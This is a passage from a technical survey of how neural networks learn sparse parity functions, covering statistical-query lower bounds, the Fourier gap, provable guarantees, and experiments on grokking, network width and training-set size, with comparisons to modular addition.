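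Finding the set by trying all candidates takes on the order of n^k attempts. Linear algebra is much faster for large k. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, each example becomes an equation, modulo 2, in n unknowns that indicate which positions belong to S. Gaussian elimination can solve this system once it has n independent equations, which takes about 42 random examples when n = 40. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the running time for m equations as proportional to mn², or about 67,000 operations for m = 42 and n = 40.

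Elimination fails when labels contain errors. If 10% of them are wrong, a batch of 42 examples is free of errors only about 1% of the time, and that chance shrinks exponentially as n grows. Barak and colleagues report a widespread belief that, with even slight noise, the number of steps any algorithm needs to learn a sparse parity grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) bases a hardness proof on the related assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can recover a random parity from noisy labels. The bound for gradient methods does not depend on either assumption.

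### The statistical-query bound

Gradient descent works with averages over examples. The statistical-query model captures this restriction by hiding individual examples from the algorithm. The algorithm instead submits a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of q to within an error of τ.

Because y is always +1 or −1, any query has the form a(x) + y·b(x), with b between −1 and 1. Its average is

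average of a(x) + average of b(x)·χ_S(x)

Only the second term depends on the hidden set. Since the parities are orthogonal, these second terms behave like the coordinates of b along perpendicular axes, and their squares, added over all possible sets, come to at most 1. At most 1/τ² sets can therefore have a term larger than τ. For all the others, the average of a(x) alone is an acceptable answer, and it reveals nothing. Each query thus rules out at most 1/τ² candidates, and T queries can find the set only if

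T/τ² ≥ about n^k

where the constant depends on k. For n = 40 and k = 3, a tolerance of 0.1 means at least 99 queries. With a tolerance of 0.01 the bound would allow a single query, so it says little about such small cases.

An average over N examples has an error of about 1/√N, so an error of τ corresponds to about 1/τ² examples. The bound then sets a minimum for the number of queries times the number of examples, so a method that takes many averages from the same examples can need fewer of them. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) counts one query for each weight in the first layer. A network with r neurons has rn such weights, so the bound becomes roughly N ≥ n^(k−1)/r. For a network of fixed width, the required number of examples grows as n^(k−1), which is 1,600 for n = 40 and k = 3, ignoring constants.

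### What the bound does not cover

The bound assumes coarse averages. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries if rounding errors in the gradient are large compared with the sampling error of a batch. But if the gradients are accurate to within 1/(8m), where m is the number of training examples, gradient descent on the same m examples can imitate any learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. For 1,000 examples that means an accuracy of 0.000125, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic easily provides. However, the proof uses a network built specially to carry out the algorithm being imitated, and nothing suggests that a standard network would end up doing so.

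A network that gets fresh examples at every step has no fixed training set to memorize, so grokking requires reusing examples, which the query bound does not account for. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) describes results in which using each example twice lowers the number required, although for targets that depend on a single direction in the input, not for parity. The information limit is therefore the only firm lower bound for a network trained repeatedly on the same examples, which might need fewer than n^(k−1).

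The model also allows the worst possible error within the tolerance, whereas errors in real training come from random sampling. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal link between the model and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) tenuous and prove limits for ordinary SGD directly. They argue that when the gradient's signal is weak, its random errors move the weights almost as in a random walk, which hardly ever lines up with the relevant directions. For a product of k smooth functions, each of a different direction, they show that SGD needs about n^(k−1) steps, with one fresh example per step. This matches the query count, but their inputs follow a bell curve rather than being bits.

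*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out that a hardness bound for a class of targets guarantees only that at least one of them is hard. This matters little for sparse parity, because standard networks initially treat all input positions alike, so every set of k positions is equally hard. The parity of all n bits has only one candidate set, so neither the number of candidates nor this symmetry explains why networks fail on it. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that one-hidden-layer networks trained by gradient descent with added noise fail to learn any fixed parity above a minimal size.

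Finally, the derivation assumes uniformly random inputs and no hints. *How Structured Data Guides Feature Learning* (Nitanda et al., 2023) found that networks need fewer examples and less width if the inputs vary most along the hidden bits. Hints also reduce the number of examples needed. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one bit of a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit parity, which takes only about n examples to learn. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise breaks a long parity into a tree of two-bit parities.

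### The Fourier gap

Although no partial guess improves accuracy, Barak and colleagues showed that the very first gradient can already point to the hidden bits. Take a single neuron that outputs the sum of its weighted inputs, or zero if the sum is negative, and set all its weights to 1. If the loss is −y times the output, the gradient for weight i is

−average of y · x_i · [sum of all bits ≥ 0]

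where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. When bit i is hidden, x_i cancels its own copy inside y, because x_i² = 1, and a product of k − 1 bits remains. When bit i is irrelevant, y·x_i is a product of k + 1 bits. The bracket amounts to a majority vote among the bits, which correlates more strongly with a product of few bits than with a product of many. The difference between the two correlations is the Fourier gap.

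For n = 41 and two hidden bits, the gradient's magnitude is 0.063 at the hidden positions and 0.0016 elsewhere. With four hidden bits, the values are 0.0016 and 0.00013. The gap is about 41 times smaller, and because the error of an average over N examples shrinks only as 1/√N, detecting it takes about 1,700 times as many examples. In general, the gap for k hidden bits is proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2), so about n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to identify the hidden set.

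Training a network to low error takes more than reading one gradient. Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer network succeeds with a width of about 2^k, again up to smaller factors, batches of about n^k fresh examples and a number of steps proportional to n, for a total of about n^(k+1) examples. The proof requires an even k, an odd n and starting weights of +1 or −1. k must be even because, when n is odd, a majority vote has no correlation with a product of an even number of bits. With three hidden bits, this particular gap therefore vanishes.

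They also analysed an idealized network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over a separate block of inputs containing one hidden bit. The weight on each hidden bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 hidden-bit weights, so all of them grow slowly while they are small and then very fast. For k of at least 3 and large n, nearly all the training time passes before the error drops below 49%. The calculation uses exact averages over all inputs, so the network has nothing to memorize. A long plateau can therefore occur without memorization, and a late jump in test accuracy is not enough to establish that memorization caused the delay.

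### Other networks that provably learn parity

In the kernel regime, learning sparse parity takes on the order of n^k examples, the counterpart of the fixed share of the table that kernel methods need for modular addition. Suzuki, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics*, proved that a network with changing features can remove k from the exponent. They train a very wide two-layer network by gradient descent with added noise and weight decay, and analyse the distribution of its neurons instead of each neuron separately. In those terms the regularized loss has a single minimum, which noisy training reaches. With N examples the test error is at most about

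k² · (log k)² · n/N

and classification becomes perfect with high probability once N exceeds about k⁶ · (log k)⁴ · n².

Unlike the other proofs, this one covers repeated training on one fixed sample, as in grokking experiments. It requires a width and a number of steps that both grow exponentially with n, so it doesn't contradict the query bound, which permits few examples when there are enough queries. The powers of k are also large. For n = 40 and k = 3, the condition for perfect classification requires about 1.7 million examples, ignoring its unknown constant, far more than the 1,600 from n^(k−1). It requires fewer than n^(k−1) only for longer inputs or more hidden bits. Suzuki and colleagues needed only 2,000 neurons in their own test with two hidden bits, so the exponential width is probably more a requirement of the proof than of the task.

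Kou and colleagues instead kept the network small and reduced the number of examples to about n^(k−1) by using only the sign of each gradient. All first-layer weights start at +1 or −1, and a gradient below a set threshold counts as zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 1, each step multiplies a weight by 0.9 and then adds 0.1, 0 or −0.1. The gradient for an irrelevant bit falls below the threshold, so its weight shrinks by 10% per step. Each neuron also has an output weight fixed at +1 or −1. If this equals the product of the neuron's starting weights on the hidden bits, the gradient term exactly offsets the decay and those weights don't change. Otherwise they shrink too, and the neuron's contribution shrinks with them. After about k log n steps, only the hidden-bit weights of the neurons that meet this condition remain.

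Each step uses a fresh batch of about n^(k−1) examples, which is just large enough for the signs to be right. Multiplying by the number of first-layer weights gives about n^k queries, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on k. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) still cites this as the result that matches the bound. However, the result depends on a tailored design in which each neuron raises its input to the power k, so the network's builder must know k. Kou and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may suffer if the data come in an unfamiliar coordinate system.

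The table compares the guarantees for fixed k and fixed error, without logarithmic factors.

| Source | Examples | Width | Steps | Examples reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | n^(k+1) | constant | n | no |
| Suzuki and colleagues, small error | n | exponential in n | exponential in n | yes |
| Suzuki and colleagues, perfect classification | n² | exponential in n | exponential in n | yes |
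| Kou and colleagues | n^(k−1) | constant | log n | no |

### Effective width and noise

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, connect the two ends of this range. They measure a network's effective width R, the number of independent directions needed to approximate the responses of its neurons, so a thousand near-copies of one neuron count as one. For nonnegative starting weights and fresh examples, they find that the hidden set becomes detectable when

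N · R ≈ n^(k−1)

up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, each neuron receives only a pool of s input bits. A smaller pool gives a stronger signal if it contains k − 1 of the hidden bits, but covering all possibilities then takes more pools, about (n/s)^(k−1). The proof concerns an idealized learner that leaves its first layer unchanged whenever every measured gradient is zero.

The same analysis suggests that once R exceeds N, the output layer may be able to memorize the whole sample using the network's initial features, before training has found any hidden bit. When R is much smaller than N, an exact fit would need very large output weights.

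*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) predicts a critical sample size numerically and compares it with networks trained by noisy gradient descent. In both the theory and the networks, test error drops from high to low as the training set grows. The basic theory captures the onset of learning but puts the transition at the wrong sample size and makes it too gradual. With extra parameters that let it weight some input bits more heavily than others, the theory matches both the position and the sharpness of the networks' transition. Moderate noise lowered the critical size.

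## Training experiments on sparse parity

Networks learn sparse parity from far fewer examples than most proven guarantees require. As in modular addition, networks trained on too few examples only memorize them. A wide network can learn the task from a smaller sample than a narrow one. Once the sample is large enough, adding more examples can slow training down.

### Small fixed samples

Barak and colleagues mostly gave their networks fresh examples at every step, but in one set of runs they drew a fixed sample and reused it, varying only its size and the weight decay. The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and trained on batches of 32 examples. With a large sample, training and test error fell together. With a smaller one, the network fitted its sample early and learned the parity rule much later. This happened even with far fewer than the n^k examples a kernel method needs. With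 the smallest samples, the network never learned the rule.

Stronger weight decay let the network generalize from smaller samples, until the decay became so strong that training failed. The runs had a limited number of steps, so some that failed might have generalized with more training.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples. Each input had 40 bits, and the label was the parity of three of them. Across five seeds, test accuracy stayed near chance (50%) long after the network had fitted the training set, then jumped to 100%.

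A sample of this size does not always cause a delay. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks learned a three-bit parity among 20 bits without delay from only about 300 examples. The delay also depends on the optimizer. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports a long plateau in test error under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, for example with three hidden bits among 100, and shortens it by changing only the update rule.

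### Progress during the plateau

Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training to see whether anything happens while accuracy is flat. A weight on an irrelevant bit moves at random, so after t steps it has moved by about σ√t, where σ is the typical size of a random step. A weight on a hidden bit also drifts steadily, by βt. If β is a hundredth of σ, the drift exceeds the random movement after about 10,000 steps.

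The largest change kept growing during the plateau, and its path looked different when the network trained on pure noise. The loss began to fall only once the weights on the hidden bits exceeded all the others.

Other measurements are also evidence against the networks finding the hidden bits by random search. Such a search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. The time to succeed depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network received. Networks also learned the parity of three bits out of 50 when 49% of the labels were wrong. Gaussian elimination fails with that much noise, so the networks were not using it.

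All these measurements come from training on fresh examples, where a network has nothing to memorize. They show that a network can make slow progress while its accuracy stays flat, but not that the same happens while a network memorizes a fixed sample.

### Sparse and dense subnetworks

In networks trained on a fixed sample, Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights first and recorded how few neurons could reproduce the full network's predictions. Before test accuracy jumped, reproducing them required a large part of the network. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three of the runs and eight in the other two.

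Eight neurons are enough to compute a three-bit parity because there are eight patterns of three bits, and each neuron can detect one of them. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a six-neuron solution. A four-neuron solution exists too, but none of their networks learned it.

They then compared the weight norm of the eventual winners with that of the remaining neurons and a random group of the same size as the winners. All three groups had similar average norms until shortly before the jump. The winners' norm then grew rapidly, while that of the other neurons slowly shrank. At the same time, the winners alone began to reproduce the full network's test predictions, and the remaining neurons did so less and less accurately. The results were similar with a tenth of the weight decay and with four hidden bits.

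This late growth is compatible with the steady progress that Barak and colleagues measured. A neuron's norm includes all 40 of its input weights, so early growth in three of them would barely change the norm.

The pattern resembles the competition between circuits in Varma and colleagues' theory. It also shows that the norm of the generalizing neurons grows while the rest of the network decays, which can't be seen from the total weight norm. Merrill and colleagues believe that this growth causes the jump in accuracy. They did not test this by holding down the norm of those neurons, so the growth could also be a by-product of whatever makes them useful.

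### Trading width for data

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, measured how width and sample size work together. They trained about 200,000 networks with one hidden layer, covering these settings:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Input bits | 50 to 300, in steps of 50 |
| Hidden bits | 3 or 4 |
| Training examples | 100 to 1,000,000, plus runs with fresh examples |
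| Width | 10 to 100,000 neurons |
| Starting weights | standard random values, or two nonzero weights per neuron |
| Training steps | 100,000, with batches of 32 and a weight decay of 0.01 |

They ran each combination 50 times and counted a run as successful if its test error fell to 10% or less.

Wider networks succeeded with smaller samples. At some sample sizes, widening the network raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. For four hidden bits among 100, networks of some widths succeeded in 96–98% of runs with 2,000 examples, whereas a kernel method would need on the order of 100 million. Extra width never lowered the success rate, apart from differences small enough to be chance.

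Edelman and colleagues attribute this to luck. Suppose each neuron starts with nonzero weights on two random bits out of 100, and four of the 100 are hidden. About one neuron in 825 starts on two hidden bits. A network of width 100 will probably have no such neuron, but one of width 10,000 will have about 12. A lucky neuron has only two bits left to find, so it needs far fewer examples to distinguish them from the irrelevant ones. Ignoring constants, the number of examples required falls from n³ to n, where n is the number of input bits. Here, that is a drop from a million to 100.

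In this idealized calculation, the required sample size is inversely proportional to the network's width, so a network n² times as wide needs a sample n² times smaller. The proof covers only the first training step, after which some part of the network approximates the rule. It doesn't show that further training would keep that part and discard the rest.

Edelman and colleagues tested the idea of lucky neurons. They trained a network of width 100 on a five-bit parity among 50 bits, kept the five neurons with the largest final norms, reset them to their initial weights and retrained them without the others. These five learned quickly, while most groups of five with new random weights did not. On average, fewer than one of the 100 neurons would have started with weights on two of the hidden bits, and about 18 with weights on exactly one, so even a partial head start probably helps. The test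 supports the claim that some neurons learn faster, but because it used fresh examples, it does not measure how few examples they need.

Extra width can substitute for examples only up to a point. Barak and colleagues trained networks up to three million neurons wide on fresh examples, and beyond a certain width the time to learn stopped falling. No width can replace the examples needed to identify the hidden set. It is still unknown how the smallest sufficient sample depends on width, because Edelman and colleagues' grid was too coarse to measure it.

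In some rows of Edelman and colleagues' grid, training began to succeed as the sample grew, failed at larger samples, and succeeded again at still larger ones. This anomaly was rarer when each neuron was initialized with weights on only two bits, and it vanished in very wide networks. They did not explain it, but found that the sample sizes at which these changes occur depend on weight decay.

### When less data is faster

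More data can also make training slower. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers on three mathematical problems, including modular multiplication. For the same number of training steps, small sets of repeated examples gave better results than large sets of examples used once.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found the same effect in sparse parity and several other tasks. They measured computation as training steps times examples per step. In one experiment, the inputs had 20 bits, six of which determined the label, and every step used the whole training set. With 16,384 examples, the network learned the rule in 1,500 steps. With all 1,048,576 possible inputs, it needed more than 2,000. Training on the smaller set took about a quarter fewer steps and about 99% less computation.

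A network trained on every possible input has no unseen inputs to generalize to, so memorization can't explain why it learns slowly. Liu, Goel and colleagues attribute the slowness to the balance between the layers. The first layer has to find the hidden bits, but its updates are proportional to the output weights, which start out small, so training is slow until those weights have grown.

They analyse this with a single neuron that learns a two-bit parity:

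f(x) = a · ½(w·x)² − 1

Here w is the vector of input weights, which always has length 1, and a is the output weight. At each step, a changes in proportion to the average of y·(w·x)² over the training set, where x is the input and y is the correct label. Over all possible inputs, this average is about 1/n at the start. In a random sample of N examples, chance imbalances add a deviation of about 1/√N. With n = 100 and N = 400, the deviation is about 0.05 and the true average about 0.01, so the output weight grows several times faster on the small sample. The larger output weight then speeds up the search for the hidden bits, even though the deviation carries almost no information about them.

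Liu, Goel and colleagues prove a bound for training that starts on a small sample and later switches to all inputs. For N between n and n², the number of steps is at most about

(N·n)^(1/4) · log n

For n = 100, raising N from 100 to 10,000 roughly triples this figure. The corresponding bound for training on all inputs from the start is about √r · log n, where r is the network's width. Both are upper limits, and Liu, Goel and colleagues expect that the second can be improved, so comparing them doesn't prove that the small sample is faster. Judging by the formulas, the small sample's advantage should increase with width, but in the experiments it was largest at width 64 and shrank in wider networks, perhaps because these stay closer to the kernel regime.

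### Testing the explanation

The experiments support the explanation that a small sample helps only by enlarging the output weights better than the theorem does. If the explanation is right, the sample's labels should not matter. Liu, Goel and colleagues tested this by training networks on a small sample with random labels before switching to a large set with correct ones. The speed-up and the growth of the output weights were similar to those from a small sample with correct labels. Random labels also helped a transformer learn modular addition.

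As expected, balancing the layers by hand removed the advantage of small samples. With smaller starting weights in the first layer and larger ones in the later layers, networks trained on all inputs could match those trained on 16,384. A higher learning rate for the first layer had much the same effect. The small sample still worked over a much wider range of starting weights, so its practical benefit is less tuning.

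Liu, Goel and colleagues also ruled out several rival explanations:

- Less noise between batches cannot be the cause, because the effect remains when every step uses the whole training set.
- Small samples contain slightly unequal numbers of +1s and −1s at each position, which could give away the hidden bits. But removing this imbalance left the speed-up intact.
- Adding the same imbalance to fresh examples helped much less than training on the small sample. To match the speed-up, the imbalance had to be as large as in a sample of about 32 examples.

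The explanation is less complete for transformers. AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts each weight's step size separately, removed the advantage in MLPs but not in transformers. Larger starting values for the weights that control attention reduced the advantage in transformers, so balance between parts of the network still seems to matter there.

### A minimum sample and a fastest sample

Small samples can have an advantage even though generalization requires a minimum sample size, because the two effects occur at different sample sizes. Below the minimum, the network memorizes and does not generalize. Just above it, the network can generalize, but slowly, and delayed generalization appears in this range. The delay shrinks as the sample grows. Beyond some size, more examples mainly weaken the chance imbalances that make the output weights grow, and training can slow down again.

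In Edelman and colleagues' runs, removing examples lengthened training when the training set was near the smallest workable size, and adding examples to larger sets sometimes lengthened it too, though not in very wide networks. Liu, Goel and colleagues found that small training sets had less of an advantage in wider networks, so the two groups may have seen the same effect. But chance imbalances do not obviously explain why some of Edelman and colleagues' networks failed at intermediate training-set sizes and succeeded at smaller and larger ones.

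Liu, Goel and colleagues saw overfitting when the sample was too small. They recommend starting with a small set and enlarging it during training, which keeps the early speed and still allows generalization. For transformers on parity, they used six stages, from 0.1% to 10% of the number of examples a run with fresh data would use. The minimum training-set size applies only to the data used at the end of training. The first stage can use far too few examples to determine the rule, since even random labels are useful there.

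### Comparison with modular addition

The four training-set sizes that worked for sparse parity are far above the information limit but below n^(k−1), the number suggested by the query bound for a network of fixed width. Two are only slightly below it, and the other two are below it by a factor of more than 100.

| Source | Bits (hidden) | Information limit | n^(k−1) | Examples used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
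| *Grokking Can Be Steered* | 20 (3) | 11 | 400 | about 300 | prompt generalization |
| Merrill and colleagues | 40 (3) | 14 | 1,600 | 1,000 | delayed generalization |
| Edelman and colleagues | 100 (4) | 22 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | success in 96–98% of runs at some widths |
| Liu, Goel and colleagues | 20 (6) | 16 | 3,200,000 | 16,384 | success after 1,500 steps |

None of these sizes is a measured minimum, so the true thresholds may be lower. For 20-bit inputs with six hidden bits, n^(k−1) exceeds the number of possible inputs, so the formula is of little use for such short inputs.

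In modular addition, the examples have to determine an arrangement of p numbers, and networks have needed at least about a tenth of the addition table. In sparse parity, a few dozen examples are enough to determine the rule, but Merrill and colleagues used 1,000, about a billionth of all possible inputs. The additional examples mainly make the weak signal from the hidden bits stand out from chance, so the training-set threshold depends heavily on how the network searches.

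A network that has learned part of the addition table can have intermediate test accuracy, as in Varma and colleagues' semi-grokking, but a parity network tends to end near 50% or near 100% because knowing only some of the hidden bits gives no better accuracy than guessing. An average of 75% over many parity runs therefore usually means that half of them succeeded. The steepness of the curve of average accuracy against training-set size reflects how much the size needed for success varies by chance between runs. None of these studies tested whether the curve approaches a sudden jump as n grows.

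The plateau before generalization also differs between addition and parity. On addition, Merrill and colleagues found that test accuracy during the plateau matched the share of test pairs whose mirror image was in the training set. This supports the same explanation for the 20% plateau in Manir and Rupa's networks. On parity, accuracy stays at chance because the random inputs have no such mirror images.

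Wider networks need less data to learn parity within a fixed number of steps, and this holds up to 100,000 neurons. In modular addition, model size most clearly affects training time, as in Song and Ye's experiments. The lucky-neuron argument may explain the difference. In parity, a neuron can start out focused on the few bits that matter, but in addition every number matters, so there is no small set of inputs for it to focus on.

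Moderate weight decay helps, but too much prevents learning, both in Barak and colleagues' sparse parity runs and in the runs on addition modulo 10 in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*.

Truong and colleagues found that the weight norm at which networks generalize varied with the amount of data on parity but hardly varied in their modular arithmetic runs. This does not refute Varma and colleagues' assumption that the generalizing circuit has a constant norm, because a network may still contain part of its memorizing circuit when it begins to generalize.

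**More data above the threshold.** In the sweeps on modular addition, more data shortened training enough to reduce total computation. Under Kataria's law, doubling the training fraction cuts the number of steps to about a quarter, so total computation halves even if every step processes the whole training set. On parity, a larger set can take a hundred times as much computation. This difference may come more from the range of sizes than from the task, since most of the modular sweeps stayed close to the threshold. Liu, Goel and colleagues also found that small sets had an advantage on modular addition, but they wrote the numbers as strings of digits and used a much larger supply of examples.

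None of these studies retrained a successful parity network on fewer examples. Doing so would measure parity's crossover size. Six or eight neurons implement the rule, so it would be easy to see when the network loses it. Repeating the experiment at several widths would show whether wide networks need less data to keep the rule or only to learn it.
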